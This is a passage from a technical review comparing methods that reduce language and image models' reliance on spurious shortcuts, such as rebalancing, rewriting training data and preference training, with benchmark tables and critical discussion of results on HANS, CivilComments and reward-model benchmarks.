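| Deep Feature Reweighting | 84.4 | 72.3 | 63.1 | 69.8 |
| InterpoLL | 84.6 | 75.6 | 66.5 | 73.9 |

The four older methods perform almost the same on CivilComments. They all improve results on HANS with little loss on MNLI, but none raises stress-test scores by more than 0.2 points. They seem to have reduced one kind of error without making the model more reliable in general. InterpoLL did best on all three harder tests, though its developers ran the comparison.

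Other recent work still uses the older methods as baselines, mostly on small models or images. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses BERT for its text experiments. *SAGE* (2026), a September preprint about images, compares its method with DFR, Group DRO and JTT. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), an April study of image classifiers with small training sets, found that Group DRO usually beat DFR but improved the classifiers less than RR-ClArC and CFKD did.

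The evidence on generative language models is thin. Korakakis and colleagues tested InterpoLL on GPT-2 and on T5 models with up to 3 billion parameters. It raised HANS accuracy from 70.8% to 77.4% for GPT-2 large and from 78.9% to 84.5% for the largest T5. They compared it only with ordinary training. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compared post-training methods, such as imitating good answers or learning from pairs of better and worse ones, on Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. On one instruction-following task, learning from pairs gave 40.1% accuracy when 10% of the training data was spurious and 37.1% when 90% was. The spurious data had a modest effect, but this result doesn't show whether rebalancing would remove it.

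A search found no 2025 or 2026 comparisons of Group DRO, JTT, DFR and product of experts on large generative models. Part of the reason may be that these methods, like causal-guided active learning, need a fixed correct answer, which open-ended tasks lack. This obstacle doesn't arise in tasks such as inference or judging, where a generative model picks from a few options.

### Where a description could help

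*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) criticises group methods because it is unclear where the group labels should come from. Liu and colleagues concede that even JTT requires someone to know about the spurious correlation to label the validation set. If that person suspects the wrong feature, worst-group accuracy can look good while the model relies on something else.

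Methods that start from errors avoid this problem during training, but a list of errors doesn't show what they have in common. Sanh and colleagues had to sort 1,000 of TinyBERT's most confident errors by hand. In 43% of them, the model had wrongly predicted "contradiction" when the second sentence contained a negation word, and in another 43% it had wrongly predicted "entailment" when the sentences shared at least five words. About one error in seven fitted neither known shortcut. The researchers noticed that words such as "dull" and "boring" often went with a prediction of "contradiction", but did not investigate further.

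JTT's errors are more mixed. On MNLI, only 2.2% of them came from the worst group, compared with 1.0% of the training data. Some of the rest may contradict other shortcuts, such as word overlap, but many are probably difficult or mislabelled. JTT repeats them all equally often. A correct description of the shortcut would let researchers separate the errors it explains from the rest.

Word counts can reveal shortcuts without using errors or group labels. Du, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Less Learn Shortcut*, call a word biased if it occurs in at least three training examples and at least 80% of them have the same label. They then give less weight to examples that contain biased words. The negation word in the invented reviews would barely qualify. In a Chinese dataset about whether two questions mean the same thing, 27% of all words qualified. Many of these could be due to chance, because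 if two labels are equally common, a word that occurs in three examples has a one in four chance of having the same label in all of them. The counts also miss any shortcut that isn't a single word.

Groups become impractical when there are several shortcuts. Three labels and the ten features that *UNMASK* selected for MNLI would make 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 possible groups. The 206,175 training examples would average 67 per group, and many groups would be empty. In the invented dataset, adding two more yes-or-no features would split the 40 positive reviews with a negation word into four groups of about ten.

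Correcting one shortcut at a time has a different risk, which is that removing a weak shortcut could make a model rely more on a strong one. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) infer this in *MiMu* from image classifiers they trained on photographs with informative backgrounds, informative watermarks, or both. The classifiers relied heavily on backgrounds and only weakly on watermarks. With both present, their accuracy on altered images was between the results for each feature alone, which suggests that the watermarks had somewhat reduced reliance on the backgrounds. A list of descriptions wouldn't prevent a model from shifting to a stronger shortcut, but it would tell researchers which other features to check after each correction.

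### The case for not describing the shortcut

Rebalancing can succeed even if nobody can describe the shortcut correctly. A confident tone is hard to define, but a model that relies on it will still make errors when a confident answer is wrong, and JTT will give those errors more weight. A model asked to describe the shortcut might overlook the tone, or might name a feature that is relevant to the task, such as speculative language. A researcher who balanced the data on that feature would remove useful information.

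The groups don't need to be exact either. Sagawa and colleagues report that Group DRO can keep worst-group accuracy high when the groups are imperfectly specified. When Liu and colleagues replaced each of JTT's errors on Waterbirds with a random example from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups seems to matter much more than the particular examples.

These methods also take little extra computation. Group DRO adds less than 5% to the training time, and DFR retrains a single layer. Neither needs a second model. JTT trains two models and Sanh and colleagues' method adds a small one, but neither requires running a large model to describe the shortcut or checking its descriptions. After training, the model needs no extra computation to answer each input, whereas averaging over edited versions of the input adds computation every time.

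Rebalancing is therefore the obvious choice when reliable group labels already exist, as they do for the identities mentioned in CivilComments. When they don't, researchers could use an accurate description of the shortcut to define the groups or to guide the rewriting of the same reviews.

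## Changing the training data with the description

In the invented dataset of 1,000 film reviews, 160 negative and 40 positive reviews contain a negation word, and 340 negative and 460 positive reviews don't. Subsampling discarded 240 reviews to break the correlation, and reweighting counted 40 reviews two and a half times each. Anyone who can describe the feature can instead rewrite some of the reviews. If a language model adds a negation word to 120 positive reviews and keeps their sentiment, each label then has 160 reviews with a negation word and 340 without. The information gain falls to zero, and the dataset still has 1,000 reviews.

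Sun and colleagues built their follow-up to the 2024 method on this idea and called it *information gain-guided causal intervention*. An intervention sets a feature to a chosen value, here by rewriting the example, instead of observing the value it already has.

### From a description to a rewritten dataset

The method starts by fine-tuning a model on the original data. Causal-guided active learning then searches this model for shortcuts, one task at a time. The aim is to make the information gain of each spurious feature B about the answer Y equal to zero, so that H(Y|B) = H(Y). Written out, this is

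Σ_b Σ_y P(b) P(y|b) [log₂ P(y) − log₂ P(y|b)] = 0

which holds when P(y|b) = P(y) for every answer y and every feature value b. Knowing the feature then leaves the probability of each answer unchanged.

Sun and colleagues also want all answers to be equally common, so their working goal is

N(y_i, b) = N(y_j, b)

where N counts the examples with a given answer and feature value. For the film reviews this adds nothing, because half of them are positive anyway. In a dataset where few comments are toxic, it would demand as many toxic comments as harmless ones, which is much stricter than zero information gain. The researchers accept approximate equality because a model is unlikely to learn very small differences.

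A feature with many possible values must be grouped into categories before it can be counted. For example, word overlap becomes low (under 0.4), medium (0.4 to 0.6) or high (over 0.6), and a person's fame becomes high or low popularity.

The next step is to find the smallest number of rewrites that meets the goal, which is a linear programming problem. Let a be the number of positive reviews that gain a negation word, and c the number of negative reviews that lose one. Balance requires 40 + a = 160 − c, so a + c = 120. Any split between the two kinds of rewrite gives the same total, but it changes how many reviews end up with a negation word, from 80 if all the rewrites are to negative reviews to 320 if all are to positive ones.

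Llama-3.1-8B then rewrites the chosen examples, guided by a few samples in its prompt. In one published case, a positive review says that "you will find yourself remembering" a film, and the rewrite replaces "remembering" with "cannot forget". A word list checks the rewrites for negation, a formula measures their overlap, and the fine-tuned model classifies people as popular or not. If a rewrite fails its check, Llama can try again, up to three attempts in all.

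These checks cover only the feature. The paper describes no check that the original answer is still correct, whereas *UNMASK* uses a second model to check this. Overlap seems the riskiest feature here, since adding shared words to a neutral sentence pair can easily turn it into an entailment.

Rewrites for the popularity shortcut deliberately change the answer. For example, "I think Curry is the greatest basketball player rather than Morgan Moses" becomes a sentence in which the author prefers Moses, so the right answer to "who is the author's favourite player?" is now someone obscure. Finally, the researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the rewritten data.

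### Results on Llama and Gemma

The training data contained 10,000 examples from each of five datasets, covering inference, paraphrase, sentiment and question answering. It also included the Lima dialogues, which the method did not change. Sun and colleagues trained both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on the data Llama had rewritten. They compared the results with ordinary fine-tuning and with Razor, an earlier method that assumes bias comes from particular words and rewrites the examples that contain them.

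| Test set | Llama, ordinary | Llama, Razor | Llama, rewritten data | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, Razor | Gemma, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 84.3 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 76.2 | 76.3 | 75.7 |
| SNLI (inference) | 71.2 | 72.4 | 75.2 | 63.6 | 64.3 | 65.8 |
| HANS (inference) | 69.4 | 70.1 | 72.3 | 65.5 | 65.7 | 67.0 |
| QQP (paraphrase) | 86.3 | 85.5 | 85.7 | 87.0 | 86.5 | 86.5 |
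| MRPC (paraphrase) | 75.3 | 75.0 | 77.4 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| PAWS (paraphrase) | 62.2 | 61.9 | 65.3 | 57.1 | 56.6 | 60.5 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 95.4 | 95.3 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| SQuAD v2 (questions) | 86.6 | 86.7 | 87.0 | 84.9 | 85.0 | 85.2 |

The training examples came from MNLI, QQP and SST-2, not from the other test sets in the table. PAWS is the paraphrase counterpart of HANS, with sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. Training on the rewritten data raised scores on HANS and PAWS by more than the variation between runs, and lowered scores on MNLI and QQP by about half a point. Gemma improved even though nobody had searched it for shortcuts, which shows that a rewritten dataset can be reused for another model.

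Scores on sentiment and question answering hardly changed, but the researchers had no challenge set for either task, so they couldn't measure whether the models stopped relying on negation or popularity. Nearly all of the measurable benefit therefore comes from correcting word overlap, which researchers had documented by 2019. Negation and popularity were also known before this work. The experiment shows that a model can rediscover a known shortcut and help weaken it, but it doesn't test the method on a shortcut nobody had suspected.

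It also corrected only one feature per task. Sun and colleagues criticise prompting because Llama 2 could handle only two patterns at a time. Rewriting could in principle handle more, but they didn't try it. The features they left out suggest one reason for caution. These include "semantic similarity" between the two sentences for inference, and words such as "tragic" for sentiment. A dataset in which "tragic" is equally common in positive and negative reviews would teach a model to ignore useful information.

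Even the sentiment feature that the paper did correct for needed interpretation. The paper lists it as "presence of negative words", which would naturally include "terrible", but the correction applies to negation words such as "not". Someone who took the description literally would have balanced the wrong feature.

Razor is a weak baseline here because it looks for bias in individual words and so cannot represent overlap. A better baseline would subsample or reweight the same sentence pairs using the same three overlap categories, to show whether rewriting is worth the extra effort once the description is available. Another useful control would have Llama paraphrase the same number of examples without balancing anything. Llama's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose from 44.7 to 52.8. None of the corrected features obviously explains this, so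 the rewriting may have changed more than intended.

InterpoLL, which blends majority and minority examples without describing a shortcut, raised HANS accuracy by 5.6 to 6.6 points on two generative models of up to 3 billion parameters. Training on the rewritten data raised it by 2.9 points on Llama and 1.5 on Gemma. The models and training data differ too much to rank the two methods, but these results provide no evidence that describing the shortcut produced a larger gain.

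### What a rewrite can add by accident

If all 120 rewritten reviews are positive, any habit of the rewriting model becomes a new spurious feature. If it often writes "cannot forget", for example, the next model trained on the data would learn to associate that phrase with positive reviews. Dividing the rewrites equally between the labels would help without requiring more rewrites. Adding a negation word to 60 positive reviews and removing one from 60 negative reviews would make the rewriter's habits equally common under both labels. Part of the problem would remain, because every rewritten review that contains a negation word would still be positive. Sending some of the other reviews through the same model, without adding or removing negation words, would reduce this remaining problem.

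Correcting one shortcut can also strengthen another. Suppose the first sentence of an MNLI pair is "The choir sang in the park" and the second is "Everyone stayed silent". An easy way to increase the overlap and keep the contradiction is to change the second sentence to "The choir did not sing in the park". This adds a negation word to a contradiction, which reinforces the other well-known MNLI shortcut, predicting contradiction from negation. Testing on MNLI or HANS probably wouldn't reveal this, because negation still predicts the label in MNLI and HANS was built to test overlap. It is unknown whether this happened in the experiment, but counting the features again after rewriting would be an easy way to find out.

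Ravuru and Srivastava had hundreds of edited sentence pairs from their tests but kept them out of training. They cite earlier work showing that edited data can introduce its own artifacts, and they wanted to use the pairs as a separate test of whether training had reduced reliance on shortcuts.

### Using tested features to define groups

*UNMASK* doesn't change the text of the training examples. The line of code that defines each feature sorts the examples into groups, so nobody has to assign the groups by hand. On MNLI, each feature gives six groups, because there are three labels and the feature is either present or absent. The program cuts these groups to equal size, repeats this for every confirmed feature, and combines the results without duplicates.

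Balancing the nine features confirmed on BERT one at a time takes only 54 groups, compared with 1,536 if every combination had its own. However, the pooled data are only roughly balanced, because a sample balanced for negation may be unbalanced for overlap.

Ravuru and Srivastava planned to use the groups for Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer. This failed on MNLI, where BERT lost 3.4 points of accuracy on ordinary pairs and did not improve on harder ones. The largest gain on HANS, 12.6 points, came from combining group-based weights with a product of experts whose bias-only model uses only the yes-or-no features. The paper also includes Just Train Twice (JTT), which repeats the training examples a model got wrong and uses no description.

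| Training method for BERT | Uses described features | HANS overall | Lexical overlap, answer no | Subsequence, answer no | Constituent, answer no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 52.4 | 9.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 58.2 | 34.2 | 25.5 | 34.0 |
| DFR, retraining the whole network | Yes | 56.8 | 27.2 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Product of experts | Yes | 63.8 | 54.3 | 15.3 | 29.0 |
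| Product of experts with group weights | Yes | 65.0 | 55.5 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

This is the closest thing to a direct comparison between methods that describe the shortcut and methods that don't. The weighted product of experts beat JTT by 6.8 points overall, but its only clear advantage was on the lexical-overlap pairs, where its scores had a standard deviation of more than 18 points across three runs. JTT did better on the subsequence pairs and almost as well on the constituent pairs.

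The rest of the difference must come from pairs where the answer is yes, which make up half of HANS. The scores in the table imply an accuracy of about 85% on those pairs for JTT and 93% for the weighted product of experts, down from 99% with ordinary training. (The paper's text puts both methods above 97%, which doesn't fit its own subset scores.)

The result is clearer with RoBERTa. JTT lowered the HANS score from 74.5% to 72.5%, and the weighted product of experts raised it to 78.6%. JTT did better on one test, in which the inference models sorted news articles by topic without further training. It raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 57.6% to 66.5%, while the three methods in the table that used described features changed it by less than 2 points. But with BERT, JTT lowered average accuracy on that test by 12.6 points, with wide variation between runs.

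The paper cites Group DRO, the strongest conventional method, but doesn't test it. Korakakis and colleagues tested it on BERT, where it raised the HANS score by 10.1 points from 62.4%, compared with 9.4 points for JTT. Both methods ended above 71%, higher than any BERT score in the table. The scores for ordinary training differed by ten points between the two papers, which suggests that the training set-up matters about as much as the choice of method. A gain of 12.6 points from such a low baseline is therefore weak evidence that using described features works better than conventional rebalancing.

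It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on the descriptions. Ravuru and Srivastava tried ten single words in place of the described features. With the unweighted product of experts, these words raised the HANS score to 60.5%, a gain of about 8 points, compared with 11.4 for the described features. GPT-4o's proposals gave the same 60.5% without statistical filtering. Both comparisons used a single training run, so the remaining 3 points could be due to chance.

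### Results on toxic comments

The evidence for descriptions is better on CivilComments. Retraining the last layer on groups defined by the described features raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, and RoBERTa's from 55.7% to 72.1%. The published figure for DFR with hand-labelled groups on BERT is 70.1%, up from 55.6% with ordinary training, though Ravuru and Srivastava didn't rerun that experiment. The gain from hand labels was slightly larger (14.5 points against 12.9), but the program reached about the same accuracy without being given labels for race, religion or any other identity.

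The descriptions also did better here than single words that had passed the same statistical tests. Groups based on those words gave 68.2%, 3.7 points less. The comparison leaves out JTT because BERT made too few training errors, about 3%, for the method to work.

With a product of experts, the order was reversed. The ten most strongly associated words, all of them insults, gave a worst-group accuracy of 69.3%, compared with 66.0% for the described features. There are 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels. Compared with the simpler feature sets, the described features made the model more accurate on harmless comments for all eight identities, but less accurate on toxic comments for all eight. Its average accuracy over the 16 groups was 77.6%, almost the same as with ordinary training. Whether false alarms are worse than missed abuse depends on how the classifier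 will be used, so worst-group accuracy can't settle which model is better.

### Whether testing the features first pays off

Ravuru and Srivastava present their tests of reliance as a filter that keeps harmless features out of the training stage. On IMDB reviews, they skipped this filter and corrected eight sentiment features that BERT had not been shown to rely on. DFR barely changed accuracy on IMDB (92.1% before, 91.9% after), raised it by about one percentage point on SST-2, and lowered it from 79.0% to 75.3% on tweets. These results come from a single run, but they fit the expectation that correcting such features brings no general benefit.

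CivilComments allows a more direct check, since one of its ten features failed the stricter test on BERT. Leaving that feature out raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 71.8%, but the standard deviations were about 2 to 3 points, and RoBERTa did slightly better with all ten features. The edits and their validation are mainly useful for establishing whether a description is true. They account for about three-quarters of the cost of a run, and nobody has yet shown that they improve the training stage.

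A model can respond less to a named feature without getting any better at the task. After DFR retrained BERT's last layer, removing the named features in the held-out edits shifted its predictions 62% less than before, but BERT was worse at MNLI and no better at HANS. The model may have become less confident in general, which would make every shift smaller.

### Writing the shortcut into the wrong answer

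Researchers can also use a description in preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. They can add the described shortcut to the worse response, so that following it leads to the wrong choice.

*RewardExplainer* does this for reward models. It first trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. Each explanation names a behaviour and is tested in two ways. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise that response's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower that one's score. The language model is then trained to prefer explanations that pass both tests. After this training, only 43% to 45% of its explanations for RM-Mistral-7B passed, compared with 38% for GPT-4o.

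The six potential shortcuts found for RM-Mistral-7B are padding, polished language, repeating the user's own details, mentioning neighbouring topics, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. To correct them, GPT-4o rewrites the response that people had rejected so that it includes one of the shortcuts but keeps its substance. For example, "You can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes "You should expect around 70% accuracy". A filter removes failed rewrites, and the reward model trains on the remaining new pairs. A control model trains on the same amount of ordinary preference data.

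| Reward model | RewardHackBench: original | General data | Targeted data | JudgeBiasBench: original | General data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

This control is a strength, and it accounts for 60% to 71% of the improvement on RewardHackBench. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted data have a larger advantage for two of the three models. The pattern within RewardHackBench is puzzling, because several of the six shortcuts concern style, yet the targeted data did no better than general data in the style category for any model. Their largest advantage was on sycophantic responses, about 6 points for two models. The targeted data may have helped for reasons other than correcting the intended shortcuts.

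Adding the feature only to rejected responses could also teach a reward model to penalise the feature rather than ignore it, because padding and assertive wording always accompany the worse response in the new pairs. That would be a new shortcut in the opposite direction, and a harmful one for statements of uncertainty, which are often a sign of a good answer. Adding each feature to some of the preferred responses as well would be closer to the balance that Sun and colleagues aim for.

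Feng, An and colleagues (2025), in *C2PO*, apply a similar idea to the target model's reasoning. GPT-4o writes a sound line of reasoning r⁺ for each question, and then a version r⁻ that follows a named shortcut, such as assuming that a doctor is male. Let S be the average log-probability that the target model gives to the words of a text, multiplied by a constant, and let Δ = S(r⁺) − S(r⁻). Training minimises

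λ [−log σ(Δ)] + (1 − λ) max(0, δ − Δ)²

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, λ sets the balance between the two terms, and δ is the gap the researchers want. The pressure from the left-hand term fades once the model prefers the sound reasoning. The right-hand term keeps pushing until the gap reaches δ.

After this training, Llama-2-13B-chat scored 95.9% on HANS and 86.2% on MNLI, far above the 52.9% and 65.9% that Du and colleagues measured with a plain prompt. But the 15,388 training examples draw on HANS itself, and the named shortcuts include the three that HANS was built to test. The result shows that a model can learn to avoid shortcuts covered in its training, which is much easier than avoiding new ones. Feng and colleagues report 49.6% on WinoBias, a test for gender stereotypes that was not used in the training, and the six other training methods they compared scored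 between 48.4% and 50.7%.

*Inoculation prompting* (2025) uses a description without changing any example. The training prompt names the unwanted feature or asks for the unwanted behaviour, and users later run the model without that instruction. The hope is that the model will associate the shortcut with the instruction and not use the shortcut by default. The prompt would then play a role similar to the bias-only model in a product of experts. This depends on the model interpreting the description well enough to act on it, so a vague or mistaken description would probably give little protection.

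### When the right names are not enough

All of these methods assume that an accurate description makes a shortcut easier to remove. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*. They used UrbanCars, a set of composite images showing two kinds of vehicle. The images contain two shortcuts, the background and an object placed near the vehicle. The model was CLIP, which represents images and text as comparable lists of numbers, and they left its weights unchanged.

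The main method the researchers examined, PRISM, uses a language model to guess the spurious features from the class names, then learns to remove the corresponding directions from CLIP's representations. They ran PRISM and a simpler version, PRISM-mini, with the language model's guesses and with prompts in which experts named the two true shortcuts. They then trained a simple classifier on the resulting representations.

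| Method | Source of the names | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | – | 81.2 | 38.7 |
| PRISM | Language model | 61.5 | 3.2 |
| PRISM | Experts | 67.9 | 17.7 |
| PRISM-mini | Language model | 73.8 | 11.3 |
| PRISM-mini | Experts | 76.6 | 21.0 |

Better names helped, so poor guesses were part of the problem. A language model can guess that certain vehicles go with certain backgrounds, but the nearby object is harder to guess because its link to the vehicle comes from how people assembled the images. Even with the expert names, both methods scored far below a classifier with no debiasing. The worst group seems to contain only 62 images, so the exact scores are imprecise, but overall accuracy was also lower.

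Mertia and colleagues suggest that the two shortcuts are entangled in CLIP. The directions for background and object have a cosine similarity of 0.58, so removing one leaves part of the other behind, and the classifier then relies on what is left instead. Removing both can also destroy information about the vehicle.

This result counts more against PRISM's way of using a shortcut's name than against naming shortcuts in general. PRISM deletes directions from a fixed representation, whereas rewriting or regrouping the data changes which examples a model learns from. Once both features were known, researchers could have balanced the eight combinations of vehicle, background and object, but the paper doesn't include that experiment. PRISM also did better than no debiasing on two of the three datasets with a single shortcut.

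Mertia and colleagues propose an alternative that doesn't require naming the shortcuts. They select pairs of images that CLIP represents as very similar although they belong to different classes, which are effectively counter-example pairs. Of the 986 most similar pairs, 94.8% share at least one of the two shortcuts, compared with 18.1% of all 16 million possible pairs. The researchers then learn an adjustment to CLIP's representations that pushes such pairs apart and keeps images of the same class together. Worst-group accuracy rose to 81.2%.

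Causal-guided active learning assumes that similar representations indicate a shared spurious feature. Du and colleagues did not test this assumption, but the 94.8% is also evidence that it holds well for these images. It may hold less well for Llama 2, because the state of a language model about to answer may mostly encode the answer, whereas CLIP had not been trained on the vehicle task.

### Prompting, guided training and rebalancing compared

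The gains below are in percentage points over an untreated model. They come from different models with different starting scores, so they don't establish a ranking of the approaches.

| | Prompting with a description | Training guided by a description | Plain rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | A description the model can follow | An accurate description, and a judgement that the feature is spurious | Usually group labels, at least for validation; no description |
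| Access needed | The prompt; finding the description may require hidden states | Training data and the ability to train the model | Training data and the ability to train the model |
| Cost | A longer prompt for every answer | Finding features (under $10 for a full *UNMASK* run), any rewriting, and extra training | Labelling groups; under 5% more training time for Group DRO, a second training run for JTT |
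| Gain on HANS | 2.6 (Llama-2-13B-chat) | 2.9 (Llama-3.1-8B), 12.6 (BERT) | 7.3 to 10.1 (BERT) |
| Gain on CivilComments, worst group | – | 12.9 (BERT) | 13.7 to 14.5 (BERT) |
| Typical failure | The model ignores the instruction or overcorrects, and the shortcut stays in its weights | A vague description removes useful information, or rewriting adds a new pattern | Someone suspects the wrong feature, or several shortcuts leave too few examples per group |
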